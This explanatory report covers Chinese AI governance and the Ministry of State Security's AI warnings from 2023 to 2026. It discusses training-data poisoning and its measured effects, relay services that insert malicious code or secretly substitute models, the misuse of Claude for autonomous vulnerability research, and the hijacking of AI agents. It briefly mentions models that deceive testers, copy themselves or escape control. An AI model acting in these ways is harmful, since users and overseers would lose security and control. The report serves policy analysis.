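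- systems that join people and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilize public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health

In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft measures that would adapt the existing ethics review procedure to AI. Under the draft, committees would consider whether a system is fair, transparent and under human control, and smaller organizations without a committee could use an outside ethics service centre. The government issued trial measures on AI ethics review in April 2026.

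The main advantage of ethics reviews is that they are supposed to happen before research starts, whereas the CAC examines a chatbot shortly before its public release. But the ethics committee usually belongs to the organization that wants to do the research. The official list of projects that need outside review does not single out the training of very large models, so a developer could argue that a general-purpose model is not a decision system for a dangerous setting and is therefore exempt.

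TC260 published an ethics document on 19 May 2026 that is separate from the April measures but easy to confuse with them. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* explains that the document gathers existing legal requirements and common industry practice rather than creating new rules. It covers personal data, automated decisions, content labels, algorithms and intellectual property, and is meant mostly to help small and medium-sized companies.

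### Proposals for a general AI law

China still had no general AI law in December 2026. In 2023 and 2024, the State Council put a draft AI law on its annual list of bills to prepare for the legislature. Its 2025 list omitted the draft and included only legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. Concordia AI concluded that year that there was no rush to pass an AI law, although the legislature kept AI on its agenda.

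Academics have continued to write their own versions of an AI law. Concordia AI's briefing of 15 October 2026 again covered expert drafts, more than three years after the government first announced plans for a law. The earlier expert drafts would have placed extra duties on the largest AI systems, but no binding Chinese rule does so yet.

The government's caution about passing a general AI law is understandable, because such a law takes years to pass and is hard to amend, and TC260 rewrote its account of AI risks twice in two years. Officials also want companies to adopt AI quickly across the economy. Small amendments and standards let regulators respond to new problems one at a time, as they did with chatbots, content labelling and AI companions. But a standards committee cannot create penalties, give an agency new powers or oblige a company to let inspectors examine an unreleased model.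 Regulators would most need a law to do these things if they decided to control the most advanced systems more strictly.

### How this compares with the plenum's call

Xi's list, which comprises laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, is the closest thing to an official description of a finished supervision system. China has measures in each category, but very few are both binding and specifically about safety. The approval procedure for chatbots and the labelling rules are binding, but both are mainly about content, and the approval procedure dates from before the plenum.

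Early warning is the least developed part. No regulator has published a threshold, such as a score on a test of hacking or biological knowledge, above which an AI company must tell the government or stop work. No binding rule requires developers to run such tests.

Officials acknowledge some of the gaps. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technical support centre told state television in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional testing for polluted training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safeguards in models. CNR also quotes Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, who described an arrangement in which companies assess themselves, outside testers verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework likewise calls for the system of monitoring, warning and response to be "built" (构建), a verb that implies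 that much of the work lies ahead.

SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* reports that TC260 formally set up a working group on AI security in spring 2026, whose tasks include proposing an overall framework for standards. The group discussed 16 proposed national standards in Shanghai that May, at a meeting attended by more than 350 people from over 200 organizations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

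Voluntary documents can also gain force over time. TC260's 2024 advice on assessing chatbots was formally optional, but in practice companies had to meet it to get the CAC's approval, and it later became a national standard. Wen expects something similar for version 3.0 and thinks regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. If they do, the advice on agents is the most likely to gain force first, because TC260 already plans to write standards for them.

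## The Ministry of State Security's warnings to the public, 2023 to mid-2026

The Ministry of State Security's (MSS) most visible work on AI is a series of public warnings on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The spy agency published at least six between November 2023 and June 2026. It does not approve chatbots, and its posts have no legal force, but they show which dangers of AI it wants ordinary people to think about.

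### Why a spy agency opened a WeChat account

The ministry opened its WeChat account on 31 July 2023 and, in its first post the next day, called on the whole of society to mobilize against espionage. According to The Star's *China's spy agency takes to WeChat in espionage crackdown*, the account aims to promote awareness of the law, teach citizens what to look out for and give them an easy way to report suspicious activity.

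Purbrick also thinks the ministry wanted to look more professional and build legitimacy, as foreign intelligence services have tried to do on social media. Most Chinese people knew little about how the ministry worked and were afraid of it. The account also reaches beyond the party cadres and government officials who used to be the main audience for such warnings, and Chinese news media widely repeat its posts.

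Many of the posts are short stories that teach readers what a suspicious request looks like, what happens to people who leak and what they can gain by reporting. In one from October 2025, a blogger offers to pay Xiaojie, a student in Tibet, to film some locations for a travel video. Xiaojie notices that some of them are next to military sites and calls the ministry's hotline, and officers find that the blogger has approached over 100 other people. In a post from August 2025, a researcher named Zhang is arrested after selling classified data to a foreign spy, while a volunteer named Liu receives a reward for reporting a suspicious request for information.

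The China Media Project describes a later story about Dong, an employee who resented his performance reviews and sent shipping data abroad. An AI-generated presenter in the ministry's uniform narrated it. The presenter's badge number, 012339, is the ministry's hotline number, 12339, with a zero in front.

### The first AI warnings, 2023 and 2024

Chen Yixin, the minister, set out the main themes in a signed article in the CAC's official journal in September 2023, before the ministry posted its list of AI threats. According to Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*, Chen warned of cyberattacks, data leaks, disinformation and AI-driven "cognitive warfare", or attempts to shape what people believe. He thought the biggest hidden risk was an attack on the networks that run finance, energy, communications and transport, and the most common hazard was online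 rumours. He treated AI as one danger among several, and mostly as a tool used by people.

The ministry's list followed on 16 November 2023, in a post on how to deal with the national security challenges of AI. Global Times' *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023) reports five kinds of danger:

- **Data theft:** AI could help people steal sensitive information in large volumes.
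- **Cyberattacks:** hackers could launch targeted, covert attacks at any time.
- **Economic harm:** AI could replace human labour and so affect economic, social and even political security.
- **Data poisoning:** an attacker could plant harmful data in a training set, for example to make smart cars crash or to sway public opinion.
- **Military risks:** autonomous weapons could hide who was behind an attack and widen the range of strikes.

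The ministry told no story this time, and its advice was mainly for the government and the industry. *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin, lists calls for better laws, global governance and a more modern national security system. The ministry also wanted China to seize the initiative in developing AI, in line with the party's view that falling behind is a security risk.

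The post appeared a day after Xi met President Joe Biden in San Francisco. Cai noted in *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology* that China's account of that summit included AI governance among the areas for cooperation.

On 15 October 2024 the ministry warned about AI in everyday life. It said that chatbots and writing tools store what people type into them, and that AI could piece together secrets from data about people with access to confidential work. It also said that hackers could listen in through smart home devices and connected cars, that criminals could mass-produce rumours and scams, and that recommendation feeds could trap people in "filter bubbles" that foreign forces might exploit for "ideological infiltration".

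The ministry's most specific claim was that foreign intelligence agencies were already using AI to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files, and were sending them to Chinese organizations that hold core secrets. Global Times' *China's Ministry of State Security warns of risks posed by AI* (2024) does not identify an agency, a target or a date. It quotes one expert, Li Wei, who wants China to be on high alert. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which is linked to the ministry, so his support is not independent confirmation.

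### From "hidden weapon" to polluted data

The ministry's post of 16 July 2025 was more political. In it, the ministry called misused AI a "hidden weapon". Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025) reports that the ministry blamed hostile foreign forces for deepfakes meant to mislead and frighten the Chinese public. The ministry also accused "certain Western countries" and other foreign actors of running large numbers of social media accounts to stir up arguments about gender and labour disputes. It said AI-generated rumours were especially dangerous in the first stage of a "sensitive social incident", when people want news but little is available.

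The only case in the post that can be checked is a data breach. A fault in an open-source library had let some users of a foreign AI model see other people's chat titles and, in some cases, their names and payment addresses. The details match a ChatGPT fault that OpenAI disclosed in March 2023, more than two years earlier. The ministry argued that foreign spies could use such information to recruit or subvert people, but the fault was an accident. The post gave general advice to assess new risks early, be aware of national security and stay vigilant.

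Less than three weeks later, on 5 August, the ministry published a warning about polluted training data, meaning false, invented or biased text in the material from which a model learns. This warning had much less about foreigners in it. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reports the ministry's main figure, from research the ministry cited, that harmful output can rise by 11.2% if only 0.01% of the text is false. 科技日报 (2025), China's science and technology daily, adds that 0.001% false text still raises harmful output by 7.2%. A tenth of the false text therefore had almost two-thirds of the effect. Neither newspaper gives the starting level of harmful output, so it is hard to tell how serious the increase is.

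The ministry also described "recursive pollution", in which one model's false output enters the next model's training data and the errors build up. Its examples of harm were market manipulation, public panic and dangerous medical mistakes. It proposed stricter supervision of data sources, risk assessments and regular data cleaning, all of which are jobs for regulators and developers.

This post comes closest to "AI safety" in the English sense, because the failure it describes can happen without a hostile actor. The experts in the two newspapers disagreed about how much hostile actors contribute to the problem. Zhang Xi, a cybersecurity professor in Beijing, warned of hostile campaigns to plant content contrary to socialist values and wanted malicious poisoning to be a crime. But he also blamed a shortage of good Chinese text, which pushes developers towards machine translations and synthetic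 data. Shen Yang of Tsinghua University thought deliberate manipulation was usually isolated rather than coordinated.

Chen wrote for the CAC's journal again on 16 September 2025. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Chen saw the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity in certain countries' efforts to hold back its technology industry and block its international cooperation. He also warned of political infiltration, espionage, terrorism and attacks on infrastructure. In Jiang's account, AI appears only as the leading force in a new technological revolution. TC260 had made preventing loss of control one of its principles a day earlier, but Chen's themes were much closer to those of his 2023 article.

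In spring 2026 the ministry warned about poisoned data again, this time in a commercial trade. Businesses pay specialist firms to fill the web with articles about their products, so that chatbots find the articles and recommend the products. State television had already exposed the practice in its annual consumer rights programme in March. 数据猿 reports in *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓* that the ministry also said hostile foreign forces were using the technique to spread rumours. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is dated 20 April.

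### The relay-service warning in full

In a post on 8 June 2026, the ministry warned about services that resell access to AI models. *“AI中转站”风险不容小觑 国家安全部发布提示* (蔡, 2026), on a state news portal, reproduces the whole post. The services' Chinese name, *AI zhongzhuanzhan* (AI中转站), means "AI transfer station". The newsletter Sinocism uses that translation, but most English reports call them relay services.

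A relay is a middleman between a user and the company that runs a model. The ministry gave four reasons for using one: a single account works for many Chinese and foreign models, relays often charge less than the official price, Chinese payment apps work, and users can get around restrictions on foreign models. It also credited relays with filling a gap in the market. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* explains that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially serves mainland China, but Chinese developers want their models because they are better at writing code.

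The business is simple to run. *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (China Newsweek, 2026) describes operators who buy or register foreign accounts in bulk, rent a server abroad and sell access through it. One operator put the starting cost at 2,000 to 5,000 yuan. Sellers advertise a "multiplier" such as 0.1, which means a customer pays ten cents for a dollar's worth of use. The same operator believed that access bought for less than a tenth of the official price was probably obtained illegitimately, such as through free trials claimed with mass-registered accounts or stolen credit cards.

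Every question and answer passes through the operator's server, which explains most of the ministry's four warnings:

1. The relay may keep what users send, without proper encryption, and sell it to other AI companies for training.
2. It may secretly substitute a cheaper model or cut computing power, so that the answers are worse than the user thinks.
3. It may contain a back door through which criminals install harmful code, steal passwords and keys, or watch the user's computer.
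4. It may send data to servers abroad without the security assessment that Chinese law requires, and so expose personal information, trade secrets or even state secrets.

Independent testing supports the third of these. Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told China Newsweek that her group had tested more than 400 relays. Nine of them, or about 2%, inserted malicious code, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet belonging to the researchers. Customers have no easy way of knowing which relays do this. Shao Shiwei, a Shanghai lawyer, told the magazine that some operators sell users' full conversations, especially those about programming, to AI companies.

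The ministry then told users to choose authorized platforms with a direct connection to the developer and avoid those whose origin, licensing or security was unclear. It advised them to remove sensitive details from their material before using a relay, change access keys regularly and switch off unnecessary sharing functions. If they saw strange charges or lost access for no apparent reason, they were to stop using the service, change their passwords, scan for viruses and keep the evidence. The ministry told anyone who suspected that a relay was being used to steal state secrets or otherwise harm national security to call 12339 or report it online.

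Most of this is standard computer security advice. The ministry did not forbid relays or foreign models, and it did not mention foreign intelligence agencies or name an American company. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve the mainland, so a user who insisted on an authorized connection would have trouble reaching their models. In the post, *anquan* mostly means security against thieves and spies, although the warning about inferior models is closer to product safety.

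The White House had warned about the same trade in April 2026, saying that Chinese entities were using networks of intermediary accounts to access advanced American AI. It was worried about American technology reaching China, not about the ministry's concern that Chinese data was leaving the country.

### Rules and enforcement

No rule is known to have come from these warnings. Action against relays continued after the June post but had started earlier. Feng reports in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* that in the first half of 2024 the CAC and local authorities punished several website operators who sold access to ChatGPT. In May 2026 a Shanghai relay operator known online as Guapi announced that police had held him for 37 days for obtaining model access illegally. He was out on bail and expected a conviction. Shao thinks bypassing a foreign platform's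 technical protections could count as breaking into a computer system under China's existing criminal law, so the police did not need a new rule on AI.

The ministry's post refers to a campaign against the misuse of AI that the CAC had begun in April. By July the CAC had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Its targets included companies that had not filed their models, a category that could in principle cover relays selling foreign models. The second phase, described in 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), covered fake, violent and vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children. Neither report mentions relays.

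钛媒体's *AI中转站的生死一梦*, an article by an outside contributor to a Chinese technology site, gives the strongest account of a crackdown. It reports that police and internet regulators closed a number of relays in 2026, and quotes a rough estimate from people in the trade that 60% to 70% of relays findable online disappeared in the three months after May. There is no official count. Many relays last only one to three months anyway, and some reopen under a new address, so not every closure can be attributed to the police or the ministry. The trade survived, and in September *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reported that relays were still helping people in China get around American restrictions. The article's headline gives 80,000 servers, but its summary gives over 10,800.

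The record on polluted data is similar. The CAC's campaign also covered data poisoning, and officials removed nine open-source datasets that broke the rules. They acted at least eight months after the ministry's August 2025 warning and soon after the television programme. The programme is at least as likely as the warning to have prompted them.

MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) interpreted the relay post as a sign that Beijing was extending its scrutiny from AI developers to the services that connect them with users. The arrests are consistent with this interpretation, but the ministry announced no inspections or penalties of its own.

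### What recurs and what is missing

The table sorts the warnings by kind of danger. A dash means that the danger is minor or absent in press reports of the warning or, for the relay post, in the full text.

| Warning | Espionage | Data leaks | Disinformation | Cyberattack | Foreign technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, September 2023 | – | Leaks in general | Rumours, cognitive warfare | Infrastructure, party and defence bodies | – |
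| November 2023 | – | Large-scale theft | Poisoned data that sways opinion | Covert hacking | – |
| October 2024 | Phishing by foreign agencies | Chatbots and smart devices | Fake content, filter bubbles | Hacked cars and homes | – |
| July 2025 | Recruitment with leaked data | Foreign chatbot's breach | Deepfakes, foreign-run accounts | – | Faulty foreign chatbot |
| August 2025 | – | – | False training data | – | – |
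| Chen, September 2025 | Spying online | Theft by hackers | Political infiltration | Infrastructure | Foreign control of technology and rules |
| Spring 2026 | – | – | Articles planted for chatbots | – | – |
| June 2026 | Theft of state secrets | Relays that keep, sell or export data | – | Back doors | Access to foreign models |

Every warning except the last mentions disinformation, which fits the doctrine's priority on political security. Nearly as many mention data leaks. The main topics added since 2023 are the quality of training data and the risks of the services people use to access models. The ministry first described poisoning as the work of attackers, but by August 2025 it also used the term to cover carelessness, and by 2026 advertising.

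The ministry's public warnings did not mention loss of control, models that deceive their testers or copy themselves, or AI help with biological or chemical weapons, although TC260 had written about such risks since 2024. The closest was a passage on autonomous weapons in November 2023, but its concern was that people would use them to hide an attack, not that operators would lose control of them. The ministry may discuss other risks in private. Its public warnings are for people who use AI, who can do little about a model that escapes from a laboratory. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen gave a fuller list of AI risks in September 2026.

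### Advice or suspicion

Purbrick thinks the WeChat campaign aims both to teach people about real threats and to make them suspicious of the United States and the West. He criticizes the ministry for encouraging paranoia about foreign spies, but also notes that the US Central Intelligence Agency released two polished recruitment videos for Chinese viewers in May 2025. The ministry's warnings about foreign recruiters therefore have a factual basis.

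The AI posts vary a good deal in this respect. The relay post gives people ways to protect themselves, and outside research supports part of its advice. The July 2025 post offers little advice beyond being wary, and it presents arguments about gender and work as openings for foreign enemies. People in China can have such arguments without foreign involvement, and the post gives readers no way to tell which ones foreigners have stirred up. The claim that foreign forces made the deepfakes also rests on the ministry's word alone. Someone who took the post seriously might report a neighbour's complaint about unpaid wages, which would help the party watch for unrest but would not address any risk from AI.

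The ministry's AI posts also go well beyond espionage. They cover medical errors, misleading advertising and customers who pay for one model and get another, all of which a health, market or internet regulator could handle. So far the ministry has commented on these subjects without claiming new powers. In the relay post, it asked people to use its hotline to report only threats to national security, and it pointed to the CAC's campaign for the wider clean-up of AI services.

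## Cyber-capable AI models and the state security minister's six risks in 2026

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) wrote its WeChat warnings about AI mostly for ordinary users. In 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, also wrote two long articles for officials. In April he discussed China's security as a whole and treated military AI as part of a contest between great powers. In September he wrote only about AI, listing six risks and naming two American models with advanced hacking abilities. Xi Jinping had given a speech on governing AI in July. Both Xi and Chen want China to develop the technology quickly while controlling it.

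### Models that find software flaws

Most hacking depends on mistakes in software. An attacker has to find a mistake, write code that exploits it, and often combine several exploits to get from a public website, for example, to the computers that run a power station. By 2026 AI models could do much of this work. Chen named two of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. When it released version 5.2 in November 2026, it invited organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply, and offered everyone else the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Defenders can use such models to find and repair security flaws before attackers exploit them. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially serves mainland China, so Chinese banks and power companies have no authorized way to use their cyber-capable models.

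Western governments were worried too. Martin reports that in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that the most capable models could reshape cyber operations within months. By mid-September, reports of software flaws had reached record levels, which was evidence of the models' abilities. The evidence of damage was weaker, because cyberattacks had not risen to match.

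Some of China's best-known computer scientists treated the danger as shared by all countries. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin met foreign colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April. According to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news item from the Tsinghua University institute that Zhang founded, they signed a statement on AI-driven attacks, warning that non-state groups with limited skills could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. The scientists wanted governments to cooperate against this threat and the misuse of biology.

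### The April article on military AI

Chen's first article appeared in *Qiushi* on 15 April, exactly 12 years after Xi announced the comprehensive national security concept. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists the six kinds of threat he described: foreign-backed subversion, coercion by hegemonic powers, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers.

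AI came under the last of these. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reports Chen's warning that military uses of AI were becoming an important front in that contest. MLex took this as a sign that Beijing feared a change in the balance of power and sharper competition with the United States.

The recent conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran seems to have influenced Chen. Trivium China thought it had badly alarmed Beijing, and quoted him on the struggle over minerals, sea routes and energy, as well as on the "deep applications of AI". In April, he was concerned that other countries' military AI systems might work too well, rather than that they might fail or escape control.

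### Xi's speech in July

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July with four proposals for governing AI internationally. One was to strengthen awareness of risk and ensure that AI is *anquan* and controllable. Here *anquan* probably means both "safe" and "secure", because Xi asked for AI to stay under human control and for measures against misuse and malicious use.

The minister proposed his usual combination of laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response for both the risks inherent in AI and the risks from its use. He argued that as the technology develops faster, governments need to put safeguards against loss of control in place sooner and judge more precisely how strictly to regulate. He said AI should be a trustworthy tool for humanity.

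In a commentary on this part of the speech published on 19 July, Xinhua described China as trying to keep AI from going out of control and harming human welfare. It also insisted that making AI trustworthy did not mean putting it in shackles.

In another passage, Xi asked countries to oppose both stretching the concept of national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Xinhua connected the remark with artificial technical barriers, the politicization of scientific cooperation, and developing countries' shortage of computing power, data and skilled people. The remark therefore fits American controls on chip exports very well, although Xi did not name the United States.

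The objection is awkward for Xi because his own national security doctrine covers 20 fields and has no fixed limit. He can reply that he was criticizing countries that cite security to withhold technology from others, while his doctrine mostly covers what Chinese officials should protect at home. That difference is real, but it became harder to maintain in October 2026, when China proposed its own export controls on AI technology.

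### The minister's September article

Chen's second article appeared on 13 September in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). He had also written there in 2023 and 2025, but about cybersecurity more broadly. In *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Cowhig (2026) translates the article's title as a call to put up a strong security barrier for AI and keep its development orderly.

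Chen began by calling AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and a new field of strategic rivalry between major powers. He quoted Xi's instruction to the Politburo in April 2025 to advance AI on all fronts, improve its regulation and keep the initiative in both. He then called for faster work on a "system for preventing and controlling AI security risks" (人工智能安全风险防治体系). The article's summary places this under the 15th Five-Year Plan's reforms to modernize the national security system, the same topic as the chapter in which the Third Plenum put AI safety.

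Before turning to the risks, Chen asked officials to study eight aspects of Xi's statements on governing AI. Cowhig translates the opening ones, which are mostly about development:

- **Strategic position:** AI leads the current technological revolution and drives progress in other fields, so China must treat it as a strategic industry.
- **Development policy:** China should mobilize resources nationwide, rely on itself and concentrate on practical uses. Innovation is the main driving force and security is the baseline requirement.
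- **Values:** AI should serve the well-being of all humanity and develop in a beneficial, safe and fair way. It should help solve problems in areas such as education and health care.

The head of an intelligence agency thus began with industrial policy. This is normal for the doctrine, which treats falling behind as a security risk. Officials would read that AI was essential to the country's future before they read about the six risks.

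### The six risks

The table gives Chen's six headings and the people or problems he blames for each.

| Chen's heading | Who or what he blames |
|---|---|
| Systemic effects on political security | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
| A disruptive upgrade in cyberattack and defence | Some countries and organizations |
| Large-scale growth in stolen and leaked secrets | Foreign spy agencies, careless Chinese users, insecure agents |
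| Monopolies that make technological development less balanced | "Certain countries" with an early lead |
| Structural shocks to social governance | Opaque algorithms, bad data, laws that lag behind |
| A fundamental change in warfare | Armed forces that use AI |

**Political security** comes first, as in the doctrine. Chen wrote that China had more than 500 million users of AI products by June 2026, and that its models handled over 140 trillion tokens a day (a token is a small piece of text or other data). He was concerned that deepfakes, generated text and pictures, and automated accounts let hostile groups produce political rumours in bulk at low cost. He described this as a war over public opinion and people's thinking, and a direct threat to political, institutional and ideological security. Liu reported that Chen had already warned in 2023 of AI-driven "cognitive warfare". Chen's figures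 show how widely people use AI, but not how much hostile propaganda it produces or whether anyone believes it.

**The cyber risk** is the most specific of the six. Chen took Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new phase in which finding flaws becomes an industrial process, attack and defence are fully automatic, and AI fights AI. He wrote that some countries and organizations can now find flaws in large numbers, automatically link them into an attack path and complete complicated hacking tasks. This makes attacks cheaper, requires less skill and endangers China's critical infrastructure. Martin points out that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

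An incident reported a few days earlier supports his point about skill, but not his view of who poses the threat. Martin writes that Anthropic had caught a Chinese-speaking group using Claude for what the company called an "autonomous vulnerability research program". Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. The group had found several zero-day flaws, which the software's makers did not yet know about, in a major security product. If students can do this with an American model that is not officially available in China, the threat comes from more than a few foreign governments.

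Chen also did not discuss China's own cyber operations. Beijing routinely denies carrying out cyberattacks, although Western researchers have traced many to China. Leaked technical documents reported earlier in 2026 appeared to describe a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on infrastructure in neighbouring countries. Martin adds that the platform could have been used to train AI to help with such attacks.

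**Espionage and leaks** are the ministry's usual business. Chen wrote that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect and search internet data and build profiles of people, seeking important state data, trade secrets and citizens' private information. He also blamed Chinese users for sending sensitive material abroad by entering it into foreign AI products, which was one of the ministry's complaints in its June post on relay services. A newer concern was open-source AI agents such as one nicknamed "Lobster" (龙虾), which became a craze in the first half of 2026. An agent needs broad permissions to do things on a user's computer, and a hacker who takes over the agent gets those permissions too. Chen feared that outsiders would take control of such an agent remotely, but he did not discuss what the agent might do by itself.

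**The technology monopoly** is a different kind of risk because it comes from China's lack of access to AI, not from anything AI does. Chen accused certain countries of using their lead in theory, model design and computing power to hold others back in the name of national security. He listed their methods as company blacklists, technology controls, monopolies over industry standards and closed-source ecosystems. In his view, these methods split the world's AI supply chains and widen the gap between countries. He was largely repeating an earlier argument, since Jiang reported a year earlier that Chen had accused countries of exploiting a first-mover advantage to build "cyber hegemony".

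His criticism of closed-source ecosystems fits China's commercial strategy. Chinese laboratories have become leading supporters of open-weight models, and Martin notes that analysts see this partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence standards. His criticism is harder to reconcile with Chen's warning about open-source agents, although a country can favour open models and still want people to install agents carefully.

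**The risk to social governance** is the closest of the six to what English speakers usually call AI safety, because most of it can arise without a hostile actor. Chen was concerned that opaque algorithms and poisoned data could worsen existing prejudices, and that misuse of personal data could destroy users' trust. It may also be hard to establish who is responsible for an automated decision. More broadly, Chen complained that AI had outgrown the existing framework of law, ethics and administration.

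Six days earlier, on 7 September, the Supreme People's Court had begun to address the question of responsibility in an opinion on disputes involving AI. Zou Xuegeng, a law professor in Beijing, explained the opinion in an article that the CPC Central Committee's journal *Qiushi* republished on its website. Unless another law provides otherwise, a court will normally ask who was at fault, taking into account where people used the system, how autonomous it was and how transparent its technology was. If a chatbot's output damages someone's reputation or privacy and the provider does not act promptly after a complaint, the provider is liable. Zou expects judges to need many more cases before they know how to measure autonomy and transparency. Chen was right that the rules were incomplete, but judges were filling some of the gaps without a new law.

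The last risk is **military AI**, which the April article also covered, in less detail. Chen wrote that the side whose algorithms give it sharper perception, better judgment and more precise strikes will hold the initiative in war. His example was the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he thought AI had combined intelligence, assisted decisions, identified targets, supported combat and shaped what people believed. He wrote that AI was moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a leading one. He did not discuss the danger of an autonomous weapon attacking the wrong target, or of two automated forces escalating a fight before their commanders could stop it.

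### The risk control system

Chen's response to these risks goes well beyond the work of his own ministry. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he asked for:

- closer coordination among government departments
- stronger security reviews
- a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning
- more research on major questions such as where AI is heading
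- more research on AI's basic principles and key technologies, including chips and software
- faster progress on specific laws and regulations for AI research, development, use and oversight

The platform is the most concrete of these proposals. Xi had been asking for monitoring and early warning since April 2025, and a platform would give officials somewhere to collect the results. China Daily does not report a lead agency, a timetable or the level of danger that would trigger a warning.

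The proposal on laws may matter more in the long run. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt research and internal company use, so a law on AI research and development could cover models that a company has trained but not released. Chen's request does not show that he wanted this. Such a law could just as easily offer subsidies and access to data, much as the AI article in the Cybersecurity Law promises support for research and computing power.

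Including chip research in a system for controlling risk follows from Chen's complaint about foreign monopolies. If dependence on foreign suppliers is a danger, building better chips is a form of protection. Martin reports that Chen also wanted fair and open international rules, with technical exchanges and shared results, and that he described AI as an "international public good" that should help poorer countries catch up.

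### What Chen did not list

Chen's six risks do not include loss of control, and his description of them does not use the usual Chinese word for it, *shikong* (失控). He came closest when discussing automatic decisions, but there he asked who should take the blame. The other risks involve people using AI to cause harm or failing to protect it.

The omission stands out because Xi had spoken about loss of control only two months earlier. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, Puel (2026) notes that Chen borrowed phrases from Xi's July speech, but Chen did not turn Xi's demand for human control into a seventh risk. A day after Chen's article came out, the CAC launched version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework at the opening of National Cybersecurity Week, with loss of control among its main concerns.

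The subject also appeared in *People's Daily*, the CPC Central Committee's newspaper, which on 1 December printed an article by Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. Zhang quoted Xi's July remarks and included systems going out of control among the causes of risk to public safety and ethics. He wanted officials to monitor high-risk systems closely, keep records that inspectors can check and have people ready to take over. A provincial academic has far less power than the minister of state security, but Zhang's article makes it unlikely that Chen left the subject out because officials were forbidden to discuss it.

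A simpler explanation is that Chen runs an agency that looks for enemies, so his list covers foreign spies, hackers and armies much more than unintended faults.

### Why Beijing warns about AI and keeps building it

In September 2026, several leading figures in the American industry were calling for a slowdown in AI development. Puel names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who also suspended his company's plan to go public. Chinese executives and political leaders said little about its pace.

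China's policy had been moving away from a pause in AI development. In May the CPC Central Committee's journal *Qiushi* published an article by Yu Xiaohui, the head of a government research institute who had lectured to the Politburo in January. Yu repeated Xi's view that developing AI faster is a strategic question for China. According to Cowhig's summary, the State Council's "AI Plus" campaign extends AI to science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It includes automated research and development and uses in law enforcement. Such broad plans make it unlikely that the government wanted a pause.

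Chinese officials and scholars do not regard this as reckless, because they think regulation helps AI grow by making people willing to use it. Xi makes the same point when he compares AI to a fine horse, both fast and steady. In the article on *Qiushi*'s website, Zou Xuegeng makes the legal argument that if the state cared only about development, nothing would restrain people who fake faces and voices, but if it cared only about security, useful products such as office assistants would struggle to get started. He denies that stricter rules always make a country safer, and wants lawmakers and judges to keep adjusting them. He also supports heavy penalties after the event. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, a network operator that neglects its duties and causes exceptionally serious harm can be fined up to 10 million yuan, and the people directly responsible up to 1 million.

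Chen's list gives a more basic reason not to slow down, because most of the dangers on it come at least partly from AI that other people control. If China slowed down, foreign propagandists, hackers, spies and armies would keep their tools, and the foreign monopoly he complains about would grow stronger. Someone who accepts his list would therefore want better defences and faster research. A slowdown makes much more sense if the main danger is that the most advanced models may escape control no matter who builds them, but Chen did not list that danger.

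A slowdown by both countries would avoid part of this problem, since neither would gain on the other. But the calls Puel describes came from company heads, who could not promise that the US government or their competitors would slow down. From Beijing's point of view, agreeing to slow down while American chip controls remained could also make the American lead permanent.

Critics think the party mainly fears for its own power. Puel argues that it worries most about what AI might do to its political control, and that Beijing sees the AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve that control. On this view, the party can warn of AI's dangers and race ahead without contradiction, because it wants powerful AI that only it can direct. Chen's list supports the critics. He put political security ahead of attacks on power grids, and he called rumours a direct threat to the political system without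 citing one that had done any damage.

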